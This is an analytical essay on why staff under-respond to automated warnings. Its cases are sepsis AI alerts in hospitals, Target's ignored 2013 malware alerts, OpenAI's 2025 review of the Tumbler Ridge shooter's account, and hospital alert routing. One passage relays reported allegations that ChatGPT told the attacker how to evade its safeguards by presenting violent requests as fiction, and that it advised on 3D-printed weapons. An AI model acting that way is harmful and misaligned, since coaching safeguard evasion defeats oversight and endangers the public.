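Most patients flagged in 2012 had looked well too. In Chen (2016), *Clinicians Are Skeptical of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis*, a critical-care doctor summarizes the full results of the survey by Guidi and colleagues. Staff judged the patient stable both before and after the alert in about 80% of cases, and in a third of cases they thought the measurements behind the alert were wrong or unimportant. Yet they changed the patient's care about half the time, so they sometimes acted even when the patient seemed stable. Chen raises the possibility that they felt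 pressured by the alert to order tests and treatment that some patients did not need.

### What to do for a patient who is not ill yet

Giannini and colleagues suggest that the 2016 alert had so little effect because it came with no set intervention, often fired when the patient appeared well, and did not make clear which measurements had triggered it. They think the most important reason may be that it added little to what clinical teams had already predicted. The 2012 alert did not prescribe a treatment either, so the lack of a set intervention cannot explain why that alert changed care more, though it may have limited the response to both.

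Doing little for these patients may have been reasonable. When the 2016 alert fired, 11% of flagged patients already met the researchers' definition of severe sepsis or septic shock, and 30% had met it by 48 hours later. So of every 100 flagged patients, 89 did not yet meet that definition, and about 19 of those 89 met it within two days. By the threshold rule, treating all 89 immediately makes sense only if early treatment helps a patient who is about to develop severe sepsis at least 3.7 times as much as it harms one who is not. That benefit is measured against starting treatment when the first signs appear, so it could be small if nurses are watching closely.

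Rechecking the patient's blood pressure in two hours is a much smaller intervention than a course of antibiotics, so a one in five chance of severe sepsis easily justifies it. But the 2016 alert fired only once, and the hospital did not require anyone to reassess the patient later.

More specific advice might also help. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health workers' views on treating sepsis, reports that they valued predictions when an alert came with specific interventions or when the patient's data were hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype, SepsisLab, that recommends the missing laboratory test most likely to reduce uncertainty about the patient. Six clinicians tried it and liked it, but their opinions of a design do not show that it would improve care.

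Zhang and colleagues had earlier interviewed six clinicians about a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic records. The clinicians thought it was useless, or even an intimidating competitor. The model's accuracy may partly justify their low opinion of it. MDedge reports an evaluation by Kamran and colleagues that excluded cases clinicians had already recognized. Only 5% of the model's remaining alerts were right, and it missed 80% of high-risk sepsis cases. A model can score well by flagging patients whom doctors are already treating, because their tests and treatment appear in the record, but alerts are least useful for those patients.

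*Tempo* (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025) uses a sepsis alert as an example of a problem that developers discover too late. Clinicians found the alert largely redundant after it went into use, and its developers then rebuilt it to predict further ahead. The Pennsylvania results suggest that predicting further ahead makes an alert less likely to repeat what the doctor already knows, but also leaves the doctor with less reason to believe it and less to do about it.

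### Prompt confirmation and lower mortality

The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) has more encouraging results. Roy Adams and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University evaluated it in five hospitals over two years. According to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022), they found that, after adjustment for illness severity and how the patient presented, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours.

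Kennedy and Rudd (2022), in *A sepsis early warning system is associated with improved patient outcomes*, describe this as an association between a timely response and survival. It does not prove that responding sooner saved lives, because clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly. They would find it easier to confirm an alert about a patient with a fever and an obvious infection than one about a patient whose cancer or heart failure could explain the same measurements. The second patient might be more likely to die however fast the doctor responded. Staff on an overstretched ward might also confirm alerts late and give worse care in other ways.

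Suppose that 500 patients have an obvious form of sepsis and 10% of them die, while another 500 have a confusing form and 20% die, and that the speed of the response has no effect on survival. If doctors promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones, the prompt group contains 400 obvious and 200 confusing cases, and 80 of those 600 patients die (13.3%). The late group contains 100 obvious and 300 confusing cases, and 70 of those 400 patients die (17.5%). Prompt responses appear to reduce mortality by 4.2 percentage points, but the difference comes entirely from the mix of cases in each group.

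Adams and colleagues adjusted for severity to remove this kind of difference, but could adjust only for what the record contained. A doctor may notice confusion or an unusual history that the record captures poorly. The comparison could also understate the benefit if doctors confirm alerts fastest for the patients who look closest to death.

The Pennsylvania studies avoid this problem because they compare all flagged patients, regardless of how clinicians responded. However, other aspects of hospital care may have changed between the silent and live periods. The studies do not contradict the TREWS result. Given the number of patients, the 2016 figures are compatible with anything from a fall in mortality of about 2.3 percentage points to a rise of about 1.7. If prompt confirmation lowered mortality by 3.3 points but happened for only half of flagged patients, the average effect would be less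 than 1.7 points, which the Pennsylvania study could easily have missed. Randomly choosing which patients or wards get live alerts would address both problems, as long as researchers counted every flagged patient.

### When a nurse and a doctor share an alert

A nurse is often the first to examine a patient after a sepsis alert but usually needs a doctor to order antibiotics, so treatment can depend on how both respond. In *It Takes Two to Make It Right*, Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2025) study how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect whether physicians follow the recommended process. Executives at University Hospitals in Cleveland supported the work.

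A nurse's response to an alert could make the doctor more or less likely to act. A nurse who examines the patient and phones the doctor adds evidence that the alert lacks. But if the nurse only acknowledges the alert on the screen, the doctor may assume that somebody is dealing with it. A hospital that measures nurses and doctors separately could record a doctor's failure to act when the actual problem was that the nurse never passed on the message.

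This influence is hard to measure for the same reason as in the TREWS study. Nurses and doctors both respond faster to patients who look very ill, so their response times would rise and fall together even if neither influenced the other. Researchers need something that changes the nurse's response without changing the patient's condition, such as sending every alert to the doctor and randomly choosing whether the nurse gets it too.

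Nurses and doctors may also notice different things. *Detecting sepsis* reports that nurses suspected infection earlier among patients who later moved to intensive care, possibly because they spend much more time at the bedside. But at Pennsylvania, prescribers were about three times as likely as nurses to think that a flagged patient had sepsis. The two surveyed groups did not necessarily answer about the same patients, so this comparison does not show who was right, only that a nurse and a doctor may begin with different views of the same alert. A hospital that sends the alert to both needs a way for them to discuss their assessments. The 2012 system did this by bringing both to the bedside, which took considerable staff time.

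### The dialysis patient

Clinicians can also respond too readily. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a case from a few years earlier at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

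Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing. Kidneys normally remove extra fluid, so he warned that a large amount of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

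This is mainly Hart's account, and the hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case. The article does not say whether the woman had sepsis. The alert may have been right, since she was very ill. The danger came from linking the alert to a standard treatment protocol and then treating that protocol as an order. The hospital had a defined next step, which Pennsylvania's doctors lacked, but it did not suit this patient.

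Hart's refusal would count as a failure if the hospital were judged by how often staff gave fluids after a sepsis alert, even though the patient got prompt treatment for her low blood pressure. Rewarding high scores on that measure would also make it harder for the next nurse to object. The protocol could have avoided the dispute by requiring an immediate examination and listing kidney failure as a reason to call a doctor before giving fluids.

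Clinicians can respond to most alerts with little benefit to patients, even when nobody gives a dangerous treatment. Pennsylvania's teams reached the bedside on time after more than 90% of the 2012 alerts, but only 24% of prescribers and 35% of nurses thought the alert had improved the patient's care. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false alarms. Hospital policy required staff to check every alert, which took nurses away from patients they already knew to be at high risk.

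UC Davis Health, also in California, stopped using a wearable monitor called BioButton after a pilot of about a year. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, said its alerts were vague and nurses noticed the sickest patients faster on their own. The hospital said the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitoring. Getting nurses to answer more of the alerts would have raised the response rate and added work, with little reason to expect healthier patients.

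Neither Pennsylvania evaluation assessed whether the changes in care were right for the patients. Finding out would require a new review of patients' records, like the one in Seoul. This new review should also cover whether anyone went back to the patients whom staff had decided to watch.

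## Two cases outside medicine: the Target breach and an account flagged at OpenAI

Staff who review automated warnings outside medicine can also fail to act on them. In 2013, thieves took data on about 40 million payment cards from Target, an American retailer, after its security software had warned staff about malicious software on the network. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February. Staff at both companies considered the warning and decided against the response that might have prevented the harm. Public accounts don't make clear whether a learned model produced either warning, but the reviewers faced much the same task as a doctor with an AI alert.

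### The alerts at Target

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft from press reports and outside experts' analyses. The thieves reportedly got in with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put one program on the tills to copy card data and another on a server to move the copies out of the network. FireEye, Target's intrusion-detection software, sent an urgent alert each time the thieves installed or updated the second program.

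| Date in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 12 | The thieves enter Target's network |
| About November 28 | Antivirus software detects malicious behaviour involving the server |
| November 30 | The thieves install three versions of the second program, and FireEye sends alerts |
| December 2 | Stolen data starts leaving the network |
| Around midnight, December 2–3 | The thieves update the program twice, and FireEye sends more alerts |
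| December 12 | The Justice Department tells Target about suspicious card activity |
| December 15 | Target finds the malware and removes most of it |

The Senate staff do not name the teams that saw the alerts. *Target says it ignored early signs of data breach* (2014) relays a Bloomberg Businessweek report that a security team in Bangalore, India, received the November 30 alerts and notified the team at Target's head office in Minneapolis. Businessweek's reporters spoke to more than ten former Target employees and eight people with specific knowledge of the theft, according to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014). The Star Tribune points out that most of the sources Businessweek quoted were unnamed.

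The November 30 alerts came early enough for Target to limit the theft. After the Justice Department's call on the evening of December 12, Target found the malware in less than three days. An equally quick investigation starting on November 30 would have found it by about December 3, near the start of the two-week data transfer. The earlier investigation might have taken longer, because investigators would not have known that payment cards were involved. Still, Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, had good grounds for calling the attack preventable and blaming Target's response.

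### Why Target did not follow up

Target acknowledged in March 2014 that its security team had evaluated the activity and decided it "did not warrant immediate follow-up". *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* (Schwartz, 2014) describes this as choosing to ignore the alarms, although by Target's account the team had assessed them. In that statement, Target did not explain the team's reasoning.

The Senate staff raise the possibility that the team took the alert for a false alarm. FireEye labelled it only "malware.binary", a generic name that did not indicate stolen card data. The thieves had also disguised their malware as a product from BMC Software, which makes tools for managing computer systems.

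The team also had many other alerts to assess. John Mulligan, Target's chief financial officer, told a hearing in March 2014 that the company's systems logged more than a billion activities on an average day (Senate Commerce Committee, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, 2015). He said software narrowed these to a few hundred events for the security staff, who opened dozens of cases a day for further assessment. The staff therefore had to set aside most of the events they received. Mulligan did not say how many were false alarms, but most almost certainly were, because a company with that many real intrusions could hardly have stayed in business.

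A heavy alert load is a weaker excuse if the software marked these alerts as unusually serious. According to a news excerpt that puddingebola posted on the forum Slashdot, in *Target Ignored Signs of Data Breach*, up to five of them were at the top of FireEye's severity scale. Whether Target could have investigated every alert at that level depends on how many it usually received.

Whether checking every top-grade alert would have been worthwhile depends on how many there were, and the hearing record does not include that number. Target recorded $61 million in costs from the breach in the last quarter of 2013, and Senator Claire McCaskill cited an estimate of about $200 million for banks and credit unions. For a rough calculation, suppose that a thorough check costs $1,000, that a breach like this would otherwise happen once a decade, and that the checks would prevent the whole loss. The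 $261 million saved would pay for about 70 checks a day over the decade. Checking every top-grade alert would be worthwhile if there were fewer than that, but checking all of several hundred daily events would cost more than it saved.

If Target counted just its own $61 million loss, it could justify only about 17 checks a day. David Wagner, president of Entrust, said at the hearing that the company assessing the risk bears only part of the loss, so it may protect the data less than it should. Entrust sells security products, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

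Target had also chosen not to let FireEye delete malware automatically. Automatic deletion might have stopped the theft even if no one judged the alert correctly. It could also have removed a legitimate program by mistake during the busiest shopping weeks of the year. Leaving the decision to a person was therefore not obviously wrong, but it protects a network only if that person has time to investigate.

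By the time of the hearing, Target was separating parts of its network more strictly and limiting which programs could run on its tills. It was also requiring more users to give a second proof of identity when they logged in, and had joined a group through which financial companies share information about attacks. These changes make a break-in harder or less damaging. They would not by themselves help an analyst decide which of several hundred events to investigate, although Mulligan said Target was also reviewing how it organised its security staff.

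That review mattered because several teams reporting to different executives had worked on data security. Senator John Rockefeller, who chaired the committee, found this worrying. Edith Ramirez, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said that every company should put at least one person in charge of its data security programme. A single person in charge might have set clearer rules for urgent alerts, but the testimony doesn't show that the Minneapolis team lacked the authority to investigate on November 30.

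### The account flagged at OpenAI

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that police found her dead at the school, apparently from a self-inflicted gunshot wound.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's earlier review in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police.

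The conversations included descriptions of gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson's critical account of the same reporting, adds that some employees wanted to call but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered contacting the police, but the account of the debate comes from anonymous sources.

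OpenAI's threshold for telling the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). O'Leary says the company did not identify credible and imminent planning from what it could see at the time. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

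Closing the account did not keep the user off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for catching people who return after a ban, but the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. It then reported that account to the police.

O'Leary also describes changes to the rules for reporting users. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. The criteria now allow for users who may be about to commit violence but haven't discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. She says OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new rules if it discovered the account today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of its automated systems' cut-offs.

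Some of this work probably came before the shooting, since O'Leary wrote on February 26 that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to recently closed accounts as well as new ones, but her letter does not mention any such review. A hospital that lowers the cut-off for an abnormal test result must similarly decide whether to go back to patients it has already sent home.

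### How high should the threshold be?

OpenAI defends a high threshold by arguing that reporting people too readily causes harm. It told CityNews that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that reports raise privacy concerns. In its statement to Global News, it singled out the distress to young people and their families. Many people write violent fiction or describe violent thoughts without intending to hurt anyone, and some might stop seeking help if they feared that a company would pass on what they wrote.

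The number of users makes this argument stronger. O'Leary says that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products, but she does not say in her letter how many accounts the company flags or reports. If 50 out of 500 million users were planning serious violence, software that flagged 45 of them and only one in 10,000 of everyone else would still flag about 50,000 harmless people. Only about one flagged user in 1,100 would be dangerous. Reporting every flagged user would send police to the homes of tens of thousands of harmless people.

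However, this is an argument against reporting every flagged account, and OpenAI's staff could narrow the list. If they picked out 500 worrying accounts that included 25 of the dangerous users, one in 20 would be dangerous. By the threshold rule, reporting those accounts would be worthwhile if the benefit of reporting a dangerous user were more than 19 times the harm of reporting a harmless one. The benefit depends on whether the police can do anything useful. If reports of dangerous users prevented only one attack in ten, preventing an attack would have to be worth more than 190 times the harm of a mistaken report. Many people would accept that trade when the attack could kill several children.

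These numbers are invented, and the real ones could support either side. But this account was probably not typical of those flagged, since a dozen employees debated it. OpenAI has promised to work on transparency about its reports to the police. Figures for accounts flagged, reviewed and reported would help outsiders judge its threshold for reporting.

Requiring a risk to be imminent is harder to defend than requiring it to be credible, because a threat that is months away can be just as deadly. Under OpenAI's rule, the company would tell the police only if the risk was urgent, and after it closed the account, nobody had a clear duty to check on the user later. The company could instead have looked for a new account from the same person, or asked outside experts to reassess the conversations after a few weeks.

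A report to police might not have prevented the shooting. Castanet reported that police had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. Officers who knew that history might have taken OpenAI's information more seriously than its own staff did. Or they might have visited again and found no grounds to act.

### Were the alerts lost or dismissed?

The evidence does not support a sharp contrast between an alert lost between teams at Target and a deliberate decision at OpenAI. Target's Bangalore team passed the alert on, and the company says its staff evaluated it.

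| | Target | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the software flagged | Malware on a server | Conversations that broke the rules on violence |
| Who reviewed it | Security staff, reportedly in Bangalore and Minneapolis | Human reviewers, reportedly about a dozen employees |
| What they decided | No immediate follow-up | Close the account but do not tell the police |
| Time from flag to harm | About two days | About eight months |
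| Who would bear the cost of a mistaken response | Mainly Target | The user, the user's family and the police |

Target's staff could have investigated a server on their own network without exposing any customer to suspicion. To report the account, OpenAI would have had to give a user's private conversations to the police, who might then have gone to the user's home. OpenAI therefore needed stronger evidence to make a report than Target needed to investigate. But OpenAI's decision concerned a possible threat to life, while Target's concerned money and personal data.

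The two cases also differ in how easily the reviewers could find out more, and Target had less excuse for stopping at a first judgement. A security analyst can check what a suspicious file does and where it sends data. FireEye had reportedly already identified the addresses to which the thieves planned to send the stolen data. OpenAI's reviewers could reread the conversations, but they could not easily find out whether the user owned a gun or had a history with the police.

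### Judging a missed alert after the harm

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. At a few hundred events a day, Target's staff would have received roughly a thousand over the four days from November 30, and anyone looking back knows which few belonged to the theft. Mulligan told the senators that Target was reassessing its staff's judgements "with the benefit of hindsight", which is partly a defence but also accurately describes the problem.

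People judging the decision in hindsight also have information that nobody had in one place before. After the shooting, CityNews reported that the attacker's Roblox account had been involved in a virtual shooting spree and that she had posted elsewhere about mass shooters. A June 2025 reviewer who saw only the ChatGPT conversations had a much weaker case for calling the police than a reader who sees all of this.

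Later reports about the conversations should also be read with care. In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones alleged that ChatGPT had told the attacker how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent requests as fiction. British Columbia's attorney general said she was shocked, but The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the article did not describe its sources. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, relays another allegation about violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. If those conversations took place after June 2025, the reviewers could not have seen them, but OpenAI's failure to detect the second account would be more serious.

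A good outcome can mislead too. If the user had never hurt anyone, the decision not to call the police would have been no more or less reasonable, but nobody outside OpenAI would have heard of it. A police visit that prevented an attack might have looked like an overreaction, because no attack would have followed. Judging reviewers only by the cases that end in disaster would push them to report more and more people, and the harm from those reports would rarely make the news.

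This doesn't excuse every missed alert. Even without knowing what would happen next, an analyst could have known on November 30 that a malware warning of the highest grade deserved a closer look, and OpenAI could have known in June that a banned user might open another account.

A fairer way to judge OpenAI's decision would be to mix the June 2025 conversations with those from 199 other accounts flagged in the same period, and show them all to experienced reviewers who did not recognise the case. The reviewers would apply the old and new criteria without knowing what any of the users later did. This would also test O'Leary's claim, made after the shooting was widely known, that OpenAI would now report the account. If the reviewers reported the attacker and only five others under the new criteria, those criteria would look like an improvement. If they also reported 150 of the others, OpenAI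 would have caught this case only by reporting most flagged users to the police.

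## Whether the division of work between specialties is the cause

Many of the alerts in these trials concerned one specialty's disease but reached a doctor in another. It is tempting to blame siloed workflow, in which the person who receives a finding is not the person who would treat it and there is no dependable handover between them. For that explanation to hold, three things must be true:

1. Alerts often reach people who would not treat the problem themselves.
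2. Those people respond less than the responsible specialist would to the same alert.
3. The gap closes when the hospital reroutes the alert or makes somebody answerable for it.

If other doctors respond to alerts as well as specialists do, misdirected alerts are a nuisance but don't explain why doctors under-respond. If rerouting alerts to specialists doesn't help, the cause is probably something that affects specialists too, such as a lack of time.

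### Alerts that reach the wrong person

There is good evidence that some alerts reach people who cannot act on them. The Ottawa Hospital used rule-based reminders about hepatitis C, a liver infection that often causes no symptoms for years and that antiviral drugs can cure. If a patient had tested positive in the past six months, the software advised the clinician to order a confirmatory test or refer the patient to the hospital's hepatitis programme. *Successes and challenges of best practice alerts to identify and engage individuals* (Tandon, Castaneda and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,029 of these alerts over three and a half months. In outpatient clinics, they went to 222 physicians and, because of a programming mistake, to 415 other staff who could not act on them. Judging from the counts for physicians, more than half of the outpatient alerts went to people who could not order anything.

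On the wards, only physicians received the reminders. They got 238, cancelled 191, and placed 19 orders for the confirmatory test and 15 for a referral. The 238 reminders concerned just 14 patients, because a dismissed reminder came back the next time somebody opened the chart. This repetition is the main reason that only 8% of reminders led to a test order. The 19 test orders average more than one per patient, though some patients may have had several and others none.

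Herr, Nelson and Starren (2020), in *Design Principles and Clinician Preferences for Pharmacogenomic Clinical Decision Support Alerts*, asked eight general internists at Northwestern Medicine to speculate about why clinicians had responded to few of the alerts that warn when a patient's genes may make a drug unsuitable. Six suggested that the recipient might be the wrong person. For example, another specialty might be better placed to decide, or the recipient might not want to change a drug that a colleague had started.

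The doctors were guessing, and only eight of the 27 invited agreed to take part. Five offered another explanation, that doctors were reluctant to change a drug that was already working. Elsewhere in the interviews, six said they had no time to think about genetic information, and four were unsure how to interpret it. Reluctance to change a colleague's prescription is also not necessarily about specialty, since the colleague could be another internist.

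### Do specialists respond more to the same alert?

The evidence that clinicians outside the specialty respond less is much weaker. In Ottawa, the physicians' responses did vary by specialty:

| Physicians | Alerts received | Alerts declined |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 61 | 95.1% |
| Internal medicine | 672 | 89.7% |
| Critical care and emergency | 50 | 62.0% |

Surgeons responded least, which fits the claim that the division of work is the cause. They acted on about three of their 61 alerts, and internists on about 69 of 672, but chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in five, even before allowing for repeated alerts to the same doctor. Emergency doctors, like surgeons, don't treat hepatitis C, yet their group declined far fewer alerts than the internists, whose field includes liver disease and infections.

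Some of the internists were right to decline. Of the 139 patients who triggered reminders, 34 had already been treated and cured, and 11 triggered them only because of a software error. A liver specialist who had cured a patient would have good reason to dismiss the reminder every time, but would look unresponsive in the figures.

A larger study at a veterans' hospital in Houston also gives the claim little support. In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009) followed 1,196 alerts about abnormal scans and X-rays from November 2007 to June 2008. Radiologists, not a model, had marked each result as needing action. The researchers checked whether anybody opened each alert within two weeks and whether anybody acted on it within four. If they found no action in the record, they usually phoned the clinician to ask.

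| Who ordered the scan | Alerts | Nobody opened the alert | No timely follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 601 | 14.1% | 9.5% |
| Emergency medicine | 264 | 15.5% | 3.0% |
| All other specialties | 331 | 27.5% | 8.2% |

Alerts about scans ordered by surgeons and other specialists went unopened about twice as often as those from primary care, but the specialists' patients missed follow-up slightly less often. Clinicians could read the radiologist's report without opening the alert, and some did, so a hospital could not tell from clicks alone whether specialists were neglecting these patients. Overall, 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones had no timely follow-up, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

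The Houston figures don't refute the claim, because when a specialist ordered the scan, the patient's primary-care doctor also received the alert, and a response from either counted. A surgeon could have ignored the result while the primary-care doctor dealt with it. The ALERT trial of heart-valve messages was too small to settle the question. None of these studies randomly assigned the same alert to specialists or non-specialists.

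### Two recipients and worse follow-up

In Houston, sending the alert to a second person was associated with worse follow-up. The odds that nobody opened the alert were 2.02 times as high with two recipients as with one (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 3.36). The odds that nobody followed it up in time were 1.99 times as high (1.06 to 3.48).

Singh and colleagues suggest that each clinician may have assumed the other was dealing with the result. This is an example of diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less obliged to act when they know somebody else could. The primary-care doctor may assume that whoever ordered the scan will follow it up, while the doctor who ordered it assumes that the patient's regular doctor will. Both assumptions are sensible, but together they can mean that nobody tells the patient about a shadow on the lung. During the researchers' phone calls, seven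 clinicians volunteered that somebody else was responsible. The researchers had not asked about this, so others may have thought the same.

Clinicians left 12% of alerts unopened when only one person received them. When an alert went to two people, both left it unopened 24% of the time. If each recipient had independently missed 12% of alerts, both would have missed only about 1.4%. For independent lapses to produce the 24% rate, each recipient would have had to leave about half of the alerts unopened.

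Diffusion of responsibility is only one possible reason for this. The software added a second recipient only when a trainee, a specialist or a covering doctor had ordered the scan. Trainees typically spent half a day to a day in the clinic every two weeks, and unopened alerts disappeared after two weeks, so many trainees may never have seen their alerts. The researchers adjusted for whether a trainee had ordered the scan, but could not fully separate the effect of a second recipient from the effect of who ordered the scan.

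The odds ratio for follow-up also depends on statistical adjustment for phone calls from radiologists, later hospital admissions and the type of scan. The unadjusted rates in the table don't suggest worse follow-up for scans from outside primary care. The confidence interval starts at 1.06, so the effect could be close to zero. The finding justifies an experiment but doesn't prove that a second recipient does harm.

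Data on blood test alerts also hint that ownership matters. *Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results In An Electronic Medical Record* (Singh and Thomas, 2010) covers 1,163 alerts about four tests, including one for hepatitis C. Clinicians failed to follow up 6.8% of the alerts in time. The odds of a missed follow-up were 7.35 times as high when the result pointed to a new diagnosis as when the patient's condition was already known (95% confidence interval 4.16 to 12.97).

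A patient with a known thyroid disorder usually has a doctor who is treating it, whereas a new disorder may not yet be any doctor's responsibility. Another explanation is that a patient already in treatment is likely to have an appointment or a prescription in the next month anyway, which would make follow-up look better.

### Giving the alert an owner

Several studies suggest that follow-up improves when someone is clearly responsible for it. *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms*, a systematic review, describes a radiology department that tracked abnormal mammograms itself. Staff wrote to patients and arranged further tests, and contacted the referring clinician only if they could not reach the patient. 1% of patients went without follow-up.

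The department was responsible for getting women to their next test, not for treating breast cancer, so whoever is responsible for follow-up does not have to be the specialist who would treat the disease. The review's summary gives no comparison figure for this department, so it does not show how much the arrangement improved follow-up. In another study in the review, radiologists reminded primary-care doctors about women overdue for a six-month check. The share who missed the check fell from 71.6% to 32.5%, although the same doctors remained responsible.

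Escalation is another way to stop an alert from being forgotten when telling the right person is not enough. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, also a systematic review, describes a randomized trial in which researchers searched records for patients whose follow-up was late. They emailed the clinician, then phoned, then told the clinical director. Patients got more timely follow-up and diagnosis, but some clinicians still didn't respond, which limited the benefit.

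Some ways to improve follow-up have nothing to do with specialty. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* reports that more than 40% of American veterans with a positive test for blood in the stool may not get a timely colonoscopy. One preventable reason is that the laboratory's result does not properly reach the clinician who ordered the test. Fixing how results are sent would help even if every clinician were willing to act on them.

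In Ottawa, programmers changed the software so that only physicians received the hepatitis C reminders. Tandon and colleagues do not report how physicians responded afterwards. Since April 2023, Ontario's laboratories have also run the confirmatory test automatically after a positive first result, so no doctor has to remember to order it.

Doctors may also know about a result and not act on it. AHRQ PSNet's *Impact of an automated email notification system for results of tests pending* (2015) summarizes a randomized trial of emails to hospital doctors about tests pending when patients went home. The emails made doctors more aware of the tests, but the summary does not report whether patients got better follow-up.

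This evidence supports the narrower claim that follow-up suffers when nobody is clearly responsible for an alert. That can happen between two internists as easily as between a surgeon and a cardiologist. None of these studies compared alerts assigned to specialists with alerts assigned to non-specialists, so they don't show that matching an alert to the right specialty would help.

### Distrust of AI

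Clinicians' distrust of AI can't explain the missed follow-up in Ottawa or Houston, where the alerts came from a fixed rule and from radiologists. But it could add to the problem when alerts come from a model.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) tested this in *AI adoption by human experts*, a discussion paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. Their experiment involved 372 Danish family doctors from about a fifth of the country's practices. The doctors read about imaginary patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection and estimated the chance of a bacterial infection. They then received a test result, revised the estimate and decided whether to prescribe an antibiotic. The result came either from a dipstick, the familiar strip that changes colour in urine, or from an AI tool with the same accuracy, depending on the doctor.

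Doctors changed their estimates 41% less after the AI result than after the dipstick result, and about a third largely ignored the AI. Urinary infections are within a family doctor's responsibilities, and the two results were equally informative, so neither the division of work between specialties nor a difference in accuracy can explain the gap. The doctors who ignored the AI worked in practices that generally used less technology, but otherwise treated patients much as their colleagues did.

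However, the 41% overstates how much distrust would weaken the response to an alert. According to the figures Huang and colleagues cite, the relevant part of a dipstick test is positive in 81% of patients with an infection and negative in 58% of those without one. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result should raise the estimate to about 66%, and a negative result should lower it to about 25%. The negative result should therefore change the doctor's estimate more.

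Doctors allowed for this with the dipstick but not with the AI. When they used the AI result, they gave positive results about the right weight and negative results too little. They prescribed antibiotics equally often after a positive result from the AI or the dipstick, and the extra prescriptions came after negative AI results. An alert is a positive result, so the underuse of negative results matters less here. The third of doctors who largely ignored the tool are a better guide to how distrust might affect responses to alerts.

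The experiment is also limited because every doctor had the result in front of them and had to answer. In a busy clinic, a doctor who distrusts AI might not open the message. But a doctor might take more notice of software after seeing it turn out right about real patients.

### Radiologists who disagree with the same software

Clinicians in the same specialty can also respond very differently to the same alert. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied software that looks for pulmonary embolisms on scans at a large American health system. These are blood clots that block arteries in the lungs, and without treatment they kill more than 30% of patients. When the software finds one, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue, displays a bright orange alert and highlights the suspicious area.

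The scans were ordered because a doctor suspected a clot, so an alert about one was urgent, easy to see and part of the radiologist's job. Even so, some radiologists rejected half of the software's alerts, while others accepted nearly all of them. On average they agreed with 84%, and the share they rejected fell from 30% in the first year to 12% in the second. Years of experience did not clearly predict how often a radiologist agreed.

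This variation can't come from a division of work between specialties, but chance may exaggerate it, as it may with EAGLE's high and low adopters. By the end of the study, each radiologist was reading only about ten of these scans a month, and the software flagged only some of them.

It is also unclear which radiologists were right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which similar software caught 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. If 15% of scans had a clot, nearly half of that software's flags would be false alarms. A radiologist who rejected half of the flags could then be doing excellent work, while one who accepted nearly all of them would be relying on the software too much. The health system's own software may have been more accurate. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, so repeat scans can't settle most of the disagreements.

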